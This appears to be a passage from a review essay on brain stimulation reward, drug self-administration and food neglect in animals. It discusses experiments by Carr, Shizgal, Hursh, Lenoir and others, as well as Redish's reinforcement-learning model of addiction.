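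*Feeding, Drug Abuse, and the Sensitization of Reward by Metabolic Need* (Carr, 1996) reviews experiments from Kenneth Carr's laboratory at New York University that used a better measure. The experimenters kept the current fixed and measured each rat's threshold, the lowest number of pulses per second at which it would press 15 times a minute. A lower threshold means that weaker stimulation is enough to keep the rat pressing. When nine rats ate about 40 percent of their usual amount for three weeks, their thresholds fell along with their weight. Once they could eat freely, their thresholds rose again gradually, over days. In another experiment, food restriction lowered the threshold but didn't change the rats' top pressing speed. If the rats had just been more restless, their top speed should have increased too, so the same pulses had apparently become more rewarding.

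This need not contradict the sodium result, because the current gains value from a lasting shortage of energy or a loss of body fat, and apparently not from the kind of hunger that sends a rat to its next meal. Carr's rats had the same threshold before their daily meal as after it, although they must have been much hungrier before it. His laboratory also gave well-fed rats two drugs that together stop cells from using sugar and prevent the body from releasing its fat. The combination makes a full rat eat heartily, but it did not change the threshold.

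The two sets of findings fit together reasonably well. Conover and his colleagues changed the rats' salt balance or filled their stomachs, which are short-term changes that concern particular goods. These changes altered the value of salt and sugar but barely affected the value of the current. A meal also barely affected it in Carr's rats. Weeks of underfeeding, by contrast, seem to make the reward system more responsive in general. Carr cites an older finding that fits less well, in which force-feeding rats far beyond fullness raised their thresholds, so an extreme meal may make the current less rewarding.

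Body fat could influence reward through leptin, a hormone that fat cells release and that reduces eating. Fulton, Woodside and Shizgal (2000), in *Modulation of brain reward circuitry by leptin*, measured how rewarding stimulation was at nine sites in and around the lateral hypothalamus. At five of them, near a bundle of fibres called the fornix, long-term food restriction made stimulation more rewarding and leptin infused into the brain made it less so. Food restriction made no difference at the four neighbouring sites, and at three of these leptin made stimulation more rewarding. The researchers suggest that the first group of sites may be involved in the reward of eating, and the second in the rewards of activities that compete with eating. This would make sense, because a well-nourished animal has less reason to eat and more time for other activities, but it remains a guess. A later review,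 *Clinical Trials Required to Assess Potential Benefits and Side Effects*, describes leptin's double effect as not fully understood.

When a rat's electrode is at one of the hunger-sensitive sites, hunger raises the value of the current as well as the value of food. If the current worth 6 in the example rises evenly to 9 as the rat approaches starvation, food overtakes it four fifths of the way to starvation instead of halfway. If it rises to 12, food never overtakes it. How often this happens in real rats is unknown, because Carr and Fulton's group measured how hard rats worked for the current and did not make them choose between current and food.

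The electrode can also cause something like hunger at the same sites where rats will work for the current. Researchers call this the drive-reward paradox, since one might expect an animal to avoid being made hungry. Gigante, Benaliouad and colleagues (2016), in *Optogenetic Activation of a Lateral Hypothalamic-Ventral Tegmental Drive-Reward Pathway*, looked for separate causes of the hunger and the reward using optogenetics, in which chosen nerve cells are genetically altered so that light makes them fire. Of 84 rats, 23 both ate in response to the light and worked to turn it on. Another 11 only ate, 7 only worked for the light, and 43 did neither. The rats that showed only one effect suggest that there are two systems close together, but the researchers do not think the question is settled.

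If a rat will work to bring on a hunger-like state, we cannot assume that hunger is a discomfort that will eventually drive it away from the lever. The balance between eating and working for stimulation also changes. In *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus*, Urstadt and Berridge (2020) used light to stimulate the middle part of this region. The rats at first ate a great deal and worked only mildly for the light, but after repeated stimulation they worked for it more and ate less.

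### Does hunger act through dopamine?

Much of the recent work concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain midbrain cells release in response to rewards and signs that a reward is coming. Hunger changes how these cells respond to food. In *Modulation of cue-induced firing of ventral tegmental area dopamine neurons* (2015), the cells barely reacted to a food cue when the animals could eat freely, but did react when food was restricted. Leptin reduced this reaction.

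This would fit Shizgal and Conover's account if hunger strengthens the food signal before it reaches the dopamine cells. Stimulating the cells directly should then be equally rewarding in hungry and well-fed animals. Gnazzo, Mourra and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Chronic food restriction enhances dopamine-mediated intracranial self-stimulation*, using 13 mice that could press a lever to send half a second of light pulses to their dopamine cells. Six of the mice were fed only enough to keep them at 85 percent of their normal weight. Within two weeks, these six were pressing about 1,950 times an hour, roughly twice the rate the well-fed mice reached after more than three weeks.

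The researchers then swapped the diets. The mice that could now eat freely dropped from about 1,700 presses to 1,100, while the newly restricted ones rose from about 1,250 to 2,300. With so few animals, the difference between the groups after the swap was not statistically significant. Hungry mice may also press more simply because they move more, a problem that Carr's thresholds avoid. Still, the result agrees with Carr's and suggests that a long food shortage changes the reward system itself as well as the value of food.

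It is less clear that the same change explains what happens in rats with electrodes. For many years the leading view was that current in the medial forebrain bundle is rewarding because it excites the dopamine cells. Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage*, tested this in rats that worked for pulses of light that excited their dopamine cells. They varied the strength of the stimulation and how long the rats had to work for it, and gave the rats a drug that keeps released dopamine active for longer. With the drug, the rats needed fewer light pulses for the same reward. If current in the bundle also worked by exciting the dopamine cells, the drug should have had the same effect on rats working for current, but in earlier experiments it had not.

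Studies of brain damage support the same conclusion. According to the review *Dopamine and Beyond* (2022), rats can learn simple movements to obtain stimulation of the bundle even after extensive damage to the forebrain areas where dopamine cells send their signals. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* therefore replaces the single chain with separate routes that join further on. In this model, the brain might compare stimulation with food somewhere beyond the dopamine cells, but different rewards still end up on one scale.

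Separate routes might also help explain why hunger strengthens the current's rewarding effect at one site but not at another nearby. In *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model*, Breton, Mullett and colleagues (2013) varied the length of the bursts, and the results for three of their six rats suggested that the electrode was driving two reward circuits in parallel. If hunger acts on only one such circuit, its effect would depend on how many fibres from each circuit lie near the electrode's tip.

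## When do animals keep eating although direct reward is on offer?

Animals seem to keep eating when they have time for both food and stimulation, or when the stimulation takes a lot of work. Rossi and Stutz's self-depriving rats met neither condition, since they could eat for only half an hour a day and each burst of current took a single press. Time and effort bear on two premises of the argument for neglect: that direct reward brings more per unit of time than feeding does (premise 3), and that time spent on one is lost to the other (premise 4).

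### One hour a day or all day

Suppose a rat needs 50 minutes at a food lever to eat enough for a day. In a one-hour session, it can spend ten minutes pressing a second lever for brain stimulation and still eat enough. For every further minute at the second lever, it misses a fiftieth of the day's food, which it cannot make up later because the next session is just as short. If both levers work around the clock, the rat can eat for 50 minutes and still have more than 23 hours for stimulation and sleep, so three hours of pressing for stimulation only delays a meal.

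Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, let one rat press for electrical brain stimulation at any time for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 42,000 a day. The experimenters ended the test, and nothing in the daily record suggested that the rat would have stopped by itself.

No rat can live for 20 days without water, and hardly any could press this much for so long without food, so the animal must have stopped to drink and almost certainly to eat. Its average left plenty of time for both. At 5,000 presses an hour, a rate Olds often recorded with electrodes in the posterior hypothalamus, a rat would reach this animal's daily average of 42,000 presses in less than eight and a half hours.

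One rat is weak evidence, and its current may have been less rewarding than the one that made other rats starve. Long access protects an animal only if it sometimes turns away from the lever, whether from hunger, tiredness or a fall in the value of the current. An animal that valued the current above food however hungry it got would keep pressing through the extra hours.

Pressing the lever also leaves rats less time to eat, partly because experimenters deliver the current in short bursts. A rat that gets half a second of current per press has to keep pressing to get more. Shizgal describes experiments with long trains of pulses, in which rats readily pressed one lever to start the current and did not press a second lever that turned it off. A rat could in principle start such a train and eat while the current ran. Rossi and Stutz's playback test suggests that it might, since rats in that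 test fed normally while receiving current they did not have to work for.

Premise 4 also weakens when a reward stays available until the animal collects it. On a variable-interval schedule, a reward becomes available at an unpredictable moment, and the next press collects it. Shizgal compares two such levers to two excellent restaurants that open at unannounced times. A diner who visits only the better one misses many meals at the other. Animals facing two such levers divide their time roughly in proportion to the rewards they get from each, a regularity known as the matching law, so they still visit the poorer one. In Rossi and Stutz's experiment, every press delivered its reward immediately, and no food built up while the rat was pressing for current.

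### Open and closed economies

How much an animal will work for food depends on whether it can get food elsewhere. *Behavioral economics and the analysis of consumption and choice* (Hursh and Roma, 2019) defines a closed economy as an experiment in which the animal can get a good, such as food, only within the setting under study. In an open economy, the animal also gets the good elsewhere, usually in its home cage.

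Most laboratory experiments with food have used open economies. Hursh (1993), in *Behavioral Economics of Drug Self-Administration*, explains that experimenters commonly keep an animal's hunger constant by topping up the food it earns in the session to hold it at 80 percent of its normal weight. The animal's work therefore makes no difference to how much it eats in a day, which hides the fact that animals in nature work harder to protect their intake when food becomes harder to get.

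The price of a reward in these experiments is the number of presses needed to earn it. Demand is elastic if consumption falls steeply as the price rises, and inelastic if it falls only a little. Hursh's example of inelastic demand is petrol in the United States in the 1970s, when the price rose from 33 cents a gallon to over a dollar and consumption fell by only 10 percent. Households spent more of their money on petrol and less on other things.

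Hursh describes a rhesus monkey in a closed economy that worked for either food or saccharin-sweetened water while the number of presses required rose from 10 to 372. Its food intake fell slowly because it pressed more for food as the requirement rose. Its saccharin intake fell steeply, and it generally pressed less for saccharin. The monkey also had plain water, so it did not need the saccharin.

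Food does not always have this advantage. In another test, a monkey worked for food for 12 hours and then had a short period in which each pellet took only one press. With easier food to come, it earned far fewer pellets during the working hours when the number of presses per pellet rose, much as if the food had been saccharin. Demand for food is therefore inelastic only when the animal has no easier way to get it.

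Hunger could help explain this, since an animal with no other source of food would grow hungrier as food took more work to get. Shizgal doubts that it is enough, because animals in closed economies often keep their weight or even gain some over the range of work requirements at which they protect their intake. He favours the explanation that animals learn where food is available and where it is not. If so, hunger is not their only protection against neglect, because they also work harder for food in a place they have learned is their only source of it.

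Sessions in open economies are usually much shorter than in closed ones, as *Within-session changes in rats' food-demand elasticity* points out, so session length may explain some of the difference between them. This matters for the self-starvation experiments, where sessions were very short.

### When both food and current become more expensive

Hursh and Natelson (1981) compared rats' demand for food and brain stimulation in a closed economy. Shizgal reports that demand for food was highly inelastic, while demand for stimulation was highly elastic. As each reward took more work to earn, the rats largely maintained their food intake but gave up stimulation. Other experiments that Shizgal cites also found that rats spent less of their time working for stimulation when each burst required more presses. These rats could get no stimulation in their home cages, but they still did not protect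 their only supply of it as they would protect food.

This can reverse an apparent preference, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rat can press for pellets and bursts of current all day, and an experimenter increases the number of presses required for both at the same time.

| Presses per pellet or burst | Pellets eaten | Presses for food | Bursts taken | Presses for current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
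| 1 | 400 | 400 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 380 | 1,900 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 360 | 3,600 | 150 | 1,500 |

When rewards require the fewest presses, the rat presses more than twelve times as often for current as for food. When the requirement is ten times higher, it presses more than twice as often for food as for current. This increase cuts its meals by 10 percent and its stimulation by 97 percent, although its needs and electrode position have not changed. The rat gives up current before food, so the first row alone would be a misleading guide to which it values more.

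The matching law accounts for the falling demand for stimulation. Richard Herrnstein, who formulated the law, applied it to an animal with a single lever by treating grooming, resting and exploring as the alternative. The share of time the animal spends at the lever is then

U / (U + Uₑ)

where U is the payoff from the lever and Uₑ is the payoff from everything else. If the current pays 9 and everything else pays 1, the rat spends 90 percent of its time at the lever. If each burst costs ten times as many presses, the current pays only 0.9 for the same effort, and the share drops to about 47 percent. Food in a closed economy breaks this rule. Madden and Dake (2005) describe the usual pattern, in which animals at first press more as food becomes more expensive, and press less only when the price gets very high.

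Shizgal attributes the difference to what the rat can learn about each reward. Because the rat recognises food, it can learn that food is available only in the test chamber. It cannot tell from the current what kind of thing it is getting, so it may have no basis for treating stimulation as a scarce necessity. Shizgal notes that nobody had directly tested whether demand for stimulation stays the same when rats can also get it outside the chamber.

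A simpler explanation is that a burst of current is a small reward. Hursh suggests measuring price as the number of presses divided by the size of the reward, so halving the reward is roughly like doubling the price. He also notes that demand for any reward becomes elastic if the price is high enough. One press for a fraction of a second of current might already be a fairly high price. Experimenters can make the reward bigger by lengthening the burst, but only up to a point, because the rewarding effect levels off. They may therefore be unable to make a burst worth as much to a rat as the whole meal they can give it for a thousand presses.

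Whichever explanation is right, premise 3 holds only when the work required for the reward falls within a certain range. That range is wider for a stronger current, because how vigorously a rat pursues the reward depends on both its strength and the work it requires, as in the model that Breton and colleagues tested.

Rats that work hard for brain stimulation do not always choose it over food, even when it takes little work to get. *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (2017) compared stimulation with sugar pellets in rats kept at about 90 percent of their normal weight. In separate tasks, the rats worked more readily for stimulation than for sugar, and they were better at picking the larger of two rewards when both were stimulation. Yet when they had to choose between stimulation and sugar, some clearly preferred the sugar. Stimulation doesn't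 fill rats up as sugar can, which may explain why they kept working for it even if they valued a single pellet more.

### A substitute for both food and water

Price changes also show whether an animal will accept one good in place of another. Two brands of cola are close substitutes for a drinker who likes them equally and will switch if the price of one rises slightly. Bicycle frames and wheels are complements. Each is of little use without the other, so people keep buying them in the same proportion when the price of one rises.

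In *Economic substitutability of electrical brain stimulation, food, and water*, Green and Rachlin (1991) tested how well brain stimulation, food and water replace one another for rats. Each rat had two levers, which offered different pairs of rewards at different times. Each lever delivered its reward after a number of presses that varied around an average. Green and Rachlin changed the two levers' averages relative to each other and measured how strongly the rats shifted their pressing towards the lever that required fewer presses.

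An extension of the matching law by Rachlin, Kagel and Battalio, which Shizgal describes, puts this in mathematical terms. In a simple form, it is

B₁/B₂ = (R₁/R₂)ˢ

where B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of presses on the two levers, R₁ and R₂ are the rewards earned, and s measures how well one reward replaces the other. It equals 1 for perfect substitutes. When each lever charges a fixed average price P, the rewards earned are the presses divided by the price. Putting B/P in place of R and solving for the ratio of presses gives

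B₁/B₂ = (P₂/P₁)^(s/(1−s))

Suppose the rat presses both levers equally, and the first then requires twice as many presses for the same amount of reward. If s is 0.8, the exponent is 4, and the rat presses the first lever only a sixteenth as often as the second. If s is 0.5, it presses the first half as often. If s is −1, as might be the case for complements, it presses the first about 40 percent more often than the second, because it needs both goods and the first now takes more work to get.

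Green and Rachlin's rats shifted most when both levers gave stimulation, and least when one gave food and the other water. One would expect the second result, since a rat cannot live on water alone. But when one lever gave stimulation and the other gave either food or water, the rats shifted about as much as when both gave stimulation.

When food becomes harder to obtain, a hungry and thirsty animal does not normally switch permanently to the water lever, because water cannot replace food. This keeps its diet in balance. Stimulation can replace either food or water in the rat's choices, although it meets neither need. An animal may therefore turn to stimulation when food or water becomes harder to obtain, instead of working harder for what it needs. If stimulation displaces food, the animal could also drink less. Hursh notes that animals drink less when dry food takes more work to obtain,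 because they eat less of it.

Green and Rachlin's result does not show that rats would make this exchange even if it killed them. Shizgal describes it as a result from an open economy, in which the animals also got food and water outside the session. In Hursh and Natelson's closed economy, rats protected their food intake as prices rose. The two findings are compatible if rats readily exchange food for stimulation when more food is coming, but are much less willing to when it is not. Green and Rachlin also offered only two rewards at a time, so their experiment does not show how a rat would divide its presses among food, water and stimulation together.

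### The last burst and the next choice

After a recent free burst of stimulation, thirsty rats chose stimulation over water, an effect psychologists call priming. Shizgal suggests that the burst raises an expectation only of rewards of the same kind, much as a guest who tastes a very good hors d'oeuvre at a reception looks around for the waiter. The burst closely resembled the stimulation on offer and was unlike the taste or feel of water. If so, a free sip of water should tip the choice toward water, and Shizgal proposes testing this.

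If each burst of current makes the next more attractive, a pause in pressing should help an animal return to food. A rat with all-day access pauses whenever it sleeps, and when it wakes it chooses between the levers without having just had a burst. In a half-hour session, a rat that starts with the current may never pause for long enough. A long pause is not always enough, though, because Rossi and Stutz's self-depriving rats had one before every session. Those rats must either have found the current attractive enough to choose it first, or have tried it early in the session and then stayed with it.

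Delay between the press and the reward matters as well. Shizgal cites evidence that the value of a delayed reward falls along a hyperbola, for stimulation as well as for natural rewards. A common way of writing this is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the value of the reward without delay, D is the delay, and k sets how fast the value falls. If an immediate burst is worth 12 and k is 0.1 per second, the burst is worth 8 after a delay of five seconds and 6 after ten. A rat that can have food worth 8 at once would prefer the immediate burst, be indifferent at five seconds and choose the food at ten. Experimenters normally deliver current the moment the lever goes down, which gives it the greatest possible advantage.

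### When feeding is displaced

By the strict definition, food was in a closed economy in Rossi and Stutz's experiment, since their rats earned all of it during the half-hour sessions. The rats should therefore have protected their intake, but half of them did not, so having no other source of food is not enough to keep an animal eating. These rats may have behaved differently from those in Hursh and Natelson's experiment because the current always took only one press to get. It also came immediately and was very strong, and after the first press the rat had always just had some. The rats also had only half an hour per session to switch to food.

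Weakening any of these conditions should make feeding more likely. Morgan and Mogenson's rats chose water when the current was weak, Hursh and Natelson's kept up their food intake when rewards took more work, and the thirsty rats in the priming experiments chose water when they had not just received a burst of stimulation. The evidence on time is less direct. Valenstein and Beer's rat survived with continuous access to stimulation, but it was a single animal.

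A short feeding schedule also contributed to starvation in Routtenberg and Kuznesof's rats with running wheels. Epling and Pierce (1988) describe a vicious circle between restricted feeding and exercise that may explain this. Hard running suppresses appetite, so the animal eats less and loses weight. The weight loss makes running more rewarding, and the extra running further reduces the value of food. By contrast, Rossi and Stutz's rats kept their appetite when they received the current without having to press for it.

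One could test the role of time directly by taking rats that starve themselves in one-hour sessions and offering them the same current, for the same amount of work, with food available all day. If they ate enough to keep their weight, the short session was a necessary part of the cause. If they still starved, hunger did not outweigh the current even when they had ample time to eat.

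## Do addictive drugs displace food in the same way?

Addictive drugs can displace food, but their effect only partly resembles that of brain stimulation. Most rats prefer sweet water or the company of another rat to cocaine. An animal that stops eating while it takes a drug may also have lost its appetite or fallen ill, rather than given up food for the reward. Drugs matter to the argument for neglect because, like brain stimulation, they can produce reward directly, though by chemical means. Cocaine, for example, blocks the removal of dopamine after nerve cells release it, so dopamine builds up whether or not the animal has found anything useful.

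### Eight days of choosing cocaine

The strongest evidence that a drug can displace food comes from monkeys. In *Choice behavior in rhesus monkeys* (1978), Aigner and Balster let the animals choose every 15 minutes, day and night, between 5 grams of food and an intravenous injection of 0.3 milligrams of cocaine per kilogram of body weight. The monkeys chose cocaine almost every time. They did not choose it less often as they became increasingly deprived of food, and the researchers had to stop the experiment after eight days because of concern for the animals' health.

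These monkeys had far more time to eat than the rats that starved themselves for brain stimulation. They had 96 choices a day, and a monkey that always chose food would have received 480 grams. A monkey could have split its choices between food and cocaine, so a short feeding session cannot explain why the monkeys neglected food.

However, the frequent injections may have reduced the monkey's hunger. Cocaine suppresses appetite, and a monkey that takes it every 15 minutes probably still has some in its body at the next choice. The monkey needed food more each day but may not have felt hungrier. If so, the result doesn't fit premise 5 of the argument, which assumes that cocaine outweighed the monkey's hunger.

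### Unlimited cocaine and unlimited heroin

Bozarth and Wise (1985), in *Toxicity associated with long-term intravenous heroin and cocaine self-administration in the rat*, gave rats unlimited access to either heroin or cocaine for 30 days. A newspaper report from July of that year, *Cocaine believed more lethal than heroin*, describes two groups, 23 rats in all, that could inject themselves through a tube in the jugular vein. Ninety percent of the cocaine rats died, compared with 36 percent of the heroin rats. The cocaine rats tended to stop grooming and lost up to 47 percent of their weight, while the heroin rats groomed themselves, kept their weight and stayed in good general health.

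Not every death in such an experiment is from starvation. More than a third of the heroin rats died even though the group kept its weight, which suggests poisoning. The cocaine rats may have neglected their food, lost their appetite or become too ill to eat. Bozarth and Wise were measuring how toxic the drugs were, and their experiment could not distinguish between these causes.

Cocaine can also kill animals that don't administer it themselves. In an experiment with sets of three littermates, one rat pressed a lever for cocaine, the second received cocaine without pressing, and the third received salt water. When sessions ended after 80 infusions, significantly more rats died in the passive cocaine group than in the group that pressed for the same amount.

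### What drugs do to hunger and thirst

Rossi and Stutz played the brain-stimulating current back to their rats and showed that it had not taken away their appetite. Researchers can test a drug in much the same way, by giving it to animals that have not worked for it, but the results conflict.

In one experiment, animals had to do more and more work for each food pellet. When pellets required the most work, the animals took fewer of them if they could also take cocaine. But when the experimenter gave them matching amounts of cocaine during the session, they worked for pellets as before. This agrees with the playback result, since cocaine reduced eating only when the animals took it themselves.

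Tan, Browne and colleagues (2024), in *Drugs of abuse hijack a mesolimbic pathway that processes homeostatic need*, found that injected drugs reduce eating in mice. Fasted mice ate less in the first half-hour after an injection of cocaine or morphine, and with morphine the effect lasted four hours. Thirsty mice drank less. Mice that received daily injections for five days ate and drank less and lost weight. During three days without drugs afterwards, these mice still consumed less than others when given food or water after a night without it.

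The researchers traced this effect to the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that receives dopamine signals and is involved in motivation. They recorded the same cells while mice ate, drank and received drugs. Of 111 cells with a common type of dopamine receptor called D1, only five responded to cocaine but not to food or water. For morphine, the figure was five of 85. The cells that responded to food, water and cocaine responded most strongly to cocaine.

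We might expect this overlap if the brain values drugs, food and water on one scale, although the same cells could also respond to all three for other reasons. When Tan and colleagues used light to activate the D1 cells, hungry mice ate less and sought out the place where the light came on. When the researchers activated neighbouring cells with a different dopamine receptor, D2, hungry mice again ate less but avoided the place. A mouse may therefore eat less during something attractive or unpleasant, so reduced eating alone does not show that it prefers the drug.

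In mice, silencing cells in the nucleus accumbens prevented cocaine and morphine from reducing food and water intake. Disabling *Rheb*, a gene that helps regulate how nerve cells grow and form connections, in the same region also prevented the reduction. Bruce Hope of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, who was not involved in the research, told The Transmitter that researchers would still need to show that the drugs change the gene's activity before concluding that it is responsible (*Cocaine, morphine commandeer neurons normally activated by food, water in mice*).

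Eric Nestler, the study's lead investigator, told the same magazine that the brain in a way loses its ability to compute that the animal is hungry or thirsty. Rossi and Stutz's rats apparently had a working hunger signal and gave up food anyway, whereas in Nestler's mice the drug seems to have disturbed the signal itself. The mice never had to give up food to get the drug, so the experiment cannot show which they would have preferred. Both failures may well occur together in an animal that takes a drug by choice.

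### Sweet water against cocaine

In a review of research on animals and humans, Peele and DeGrandpre reject the claim that an animal with unlimited cocaine will always take it and neglect everything else, often until it dies. They argue that animals balance the available rewards, and that cocaine is a strong reward but not an overwhelming one. Experiments with sweet water support their argument, at least in rats.

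Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats eight choices a day between a lever that delivered 0.25 milligrams of cocaine into a vein and one that gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. The rats sampled both levers each day before choosing, and at least ten minutes passed between choices. They could eat and drink freely in their home cages.

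Ninety-four percent of the rats preferred saccharin, and the group's preference was already significant on the second day. The researchers then tried to shift it:

- They raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the dose that causes convulsions.
- They delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, although cocaine takes only about six seconds to act.
- They raised the price of both rewards from two presses to eight.
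- They gave 11 rats cocaine for six hours a day over about three weeks, during which the rats' daily intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams.

The majority still preferred saccharin each time, and none of the 11 heavy users preferred cocaine. Other rats took cocaine freely for an hour just before choosing, then switched abruptly to saccharin. A recent dose of cocaine therefore did not have the priming effect that a recent burst of current has.

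In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010) measured how much more rats valued sweet water than cocaine by increasing the number of lever presses needed to get the water. Rats chose the two rewards equally often only when sweet water required about eight times as many presses as cocaine. When both required the same number of presses, rats valued cocaine about as much as water with less than a hundredth of the usual saccharin.

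Yet when each reward was offered alone and the number of presses required rose after each one, the same rats worked about twice as hard for cocaine as for sweet water. Cantin and colleagues suspected that cocaine, a stimulant, was building up in the rats and making them press more. When they added a ten-minute pause after each reward in other rats, the difference disappeared. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, proposes instead that working for one reward and choosing between two use separate decision systems in the brain, which value cocaine differently. The pause experiment favours Cantin and colleagues' simpler explanation, but not completely, because rats that worked equally hard for both rewards with the pause still strongly preferred sweet water when they had to choose.

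These rats were not hungry, and saccharin has no calories. Their choice shows that cocaine is not the strongest reward a rat can have, but it does not show that rats would choose food they needed over cocaine. The rats may have chosen one misleading reward over another. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that intense sweetness is itself an unnaturally strong signal, because sweet receptors evolved in environments with little sugar.

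To test something closer to food, Cantin and colleagues kept some rats at 85 percent of their normal weight and offered them sugar instead of saccharin. Eight rats that did not prefer cocaine chose sugar and cocaine equally often only when sugar took 10.6 times as much work to get, compared with about 5.5 times for saccharin. The need for calories thus roughly doubled the value of the sweet drink.

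However, 16 of the 184 rats that the laboratory had tested over five years preferred cocaine to saccharin. The share stayed below 15 percent even among the heaviest past users. The experimenters then kept three of these 16 rats hungry and offered them sugar, but they still chose cocaine. These three are the closest parallel here to Routtenberg and Lindy's self-starving rats. But three is a very small sample, and because the experimenters controlled the rats' weight, nobody knows whether they would have starved.

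### Company against drugs

Rats also tend to choose company over drugs. Venniro and colleagues (2018), in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, trained rats to take methamphetamine or heroin and then let them choose between the drug and contact with another rat. The rats strongly preferred contact, whatever the dose and however they had been trained. *What does a dollar mean to you?* (2025) describes a later paper by the group on cocaine, in which every rat always chose its companion unless the experimenters greatly delayed the contact or paired it with punishment.

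Zernig, Kummer and Prast (2013), in *Dyadic Social Interaction as an Alternative Reward to Cocaine*, compared cocaine with company less directly, by testing whether rats preferred a compartment where they had received cocaine or one where they had met another rat. Four 15-minute meetings were enough to turn rats away from the cocaine compartment. The kind of company also matters. *Friend of the Devil* (2022), a review of social influences on drug use, reports that rats living in groups took less cocaine if their cagemates had never had any.

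*Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (April 2026) examined where in the brain drug and social rewards compete. The researchers trained rats for ten days to poke their noses into a hole for cocaine or heroin, and later tested whether contact with young rats would reduce their drug seeking. They concluded that it did, and that the competition takes place among dopamine cells in the midbrain. Rats would also work to have the experimenters activate the cells that had responded to social contact. Experimenters can therefore produce direct reward by reactivating cells that respond to a natural reward, as well as by using electrodes or drugs.

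### Why did the monkeys choose differently?

Dose probably does not explain why Aigner and Balster's monkeys chose cocaine and most rats did not. The rats' dose was 0.25 milligrams, or about 0.7 milligrams per kilogram for a 350-gram rat. That is more than twice the monkeys' dose, although the two species may respond differently to the same amount.

The alternative to cocaine probably mattered more. Lenoir and colleagues point out that in most of the monkey experiments the alternative was dry food with little or no sweetener, and that in some of them food took ten times as many presses as cocaine. Cantin and colleagues' rats also switched to cocaine when sweet water took 16 times as many presses. But these differences cannot be the whole explanation, because in another experiment, where both rewards took the same number of presses, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a one-gram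 sugar pellet. The pellet may have been too small, or primates may be more susceptible to cocaine than rats.

The spacing of the choices also differed. Cantin and colleagues left at least ten minutes between the rats' choices so that cocaine would not build up and suppress appetite. The monkeys' choices were 15 minutes apart but went on around the clock for eight days. Raising the number of daily choices from 8 to 40 did not significantly change the rats' preference, which suggests that it did not depend on having few opportunities. However, these rats took little cocaine once they had a choice, so they were never in the state of an animal that injects itself all day.

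Delay also affects the choice. In *Shallow discounting of delayed cocaine by male rhesus monkeys*, three monkeys chose between immediate food and delayed cocaine. The longer they had to wait for cocaine, the less it was worth to them, as with the delayed rewards that Shizgal describes. But cocaine lost value more slowly than food had in an earlier experiment.

In the Bordeaux laboratory where Lenoir and Cantin worked, past use made little difference to how often rats chose cocaine, but it did affect their choice of heroin. *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* (2013) gave rats the same kind of choice, between the drug and sweet water, and found that they chose heroin more often after long daily access to it. So cocaine's low ranking does not carry over to every drug. Heroin is also an awkward case for the argument because Bozarth and Wise's rats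 had unlimited access to it for weeks and kept their weight.

Most rats look addicted when they have no alternative to cocaine. *Large-scale characterization of cocaine addiction-like behaviors* (2024) studied rats that were offered only cocaine. It classed 445 as vulnerable, because they took more than eight infusions an hour once they had longer access, and 122 as resilient. Nearly four in five were therefore vulnerable, whereas fewer than one in ten rats preferred cocaine when they could choose between it and saccharin. Cantin and colleagues see a parallel in a survey of American soldiers who had used heroin regularly in Vietnam, where it was cheap and there was little else to do. About 90 percent of them stopped when they came home.

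### A reward that the brain can never fully expect

Most rats choose sweet water over cocaine, but some animals come to value a drug above everything else. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, Redish (2004) proposed a way this could happen gradually through ordinary learning.

His model starts from the idea that an animal learns from surprise. Redish's example is a drinks machine. If it gives you two cans for the price of one, you will be keener to use it next time, and if it gives you nothing, you will be less keen. If it gives you the one can you expected, you enjoy the drink but have nothing to learn. In reinforcement learning, the difference between what an agent gets and what it expected is the prediction error, written δ. When the agent moves from one situation to the next, the error is

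δ = γᵈ(R + V′) − V

where V is the value it had learned to expect in the old situation, R is the reward it receives, V′ is the value of the new situation, and γᵈ is the discount factor applied over a delay d. The agent then replaces V with V + ηδ, where η sets how fast it learns. Once V matches the reward, the error is zero and V stops changing.

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found that dopamine cells behave much like this error. They fire when a reward comes unexpectedly, but not when a cue has already predicted it. Cocaine raises dopamine by its chemical action, however well the animal expected the dose. Redish therefore added a surge D that no expectation can cancel:

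δ = max[γᵈ(R + V′) − V + D, D]

The agent takes the larger of the two quantities in the brackets, so the error never falls below D. Suppose the reward is 10, the surge is 1 and the learning rate is one half, with no delay and nothing of value afterwards.

| Times received | Learned value without the surge | Prediction error with the surge | Learned value with the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
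| 2 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 1.0 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 58.3 |

The learned value of the natural reward levels off at 10, while the drug's rises by half a unit with every dose after the fourth. This continued rise depends on the lower limit in the formula. If the surge were just added to the reward, the drug's learned value would level off at 11, because an expectation of 11 would cancel both.

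A meal worth 15 would at first be worth much more than this drug, but the drug would overtake it at the fourteenth dose. If hunger doubled the meal's value to 30, the drug would overtake it at the forty-fourth dose. Hunger could delay neglect in such an agent but not prevent it. In the earlier brain stimulation example, by contrast, the outcome depended on how rewarding the electrode was from the start.

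Redish used a much smaller surge in his simulations, 0.025 compared with an ordinary reward of 1. His simulated agents took the drug at first because it was rewarding and only gradually came to choose it over larger rewards. A rise in price reduced their drug use less than it reduced their pursuit of natural rewards.

He thought it highly unlikely that the value really grows without limit, since the brain adapts to repeated doses. When he made dopamine 1 percent less effective with each dose, the agents behaved much as before, but all values stayed finite. This change is important to the argument about neglect because an animal that is hungry enough might then go back to food.

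### Testing the model

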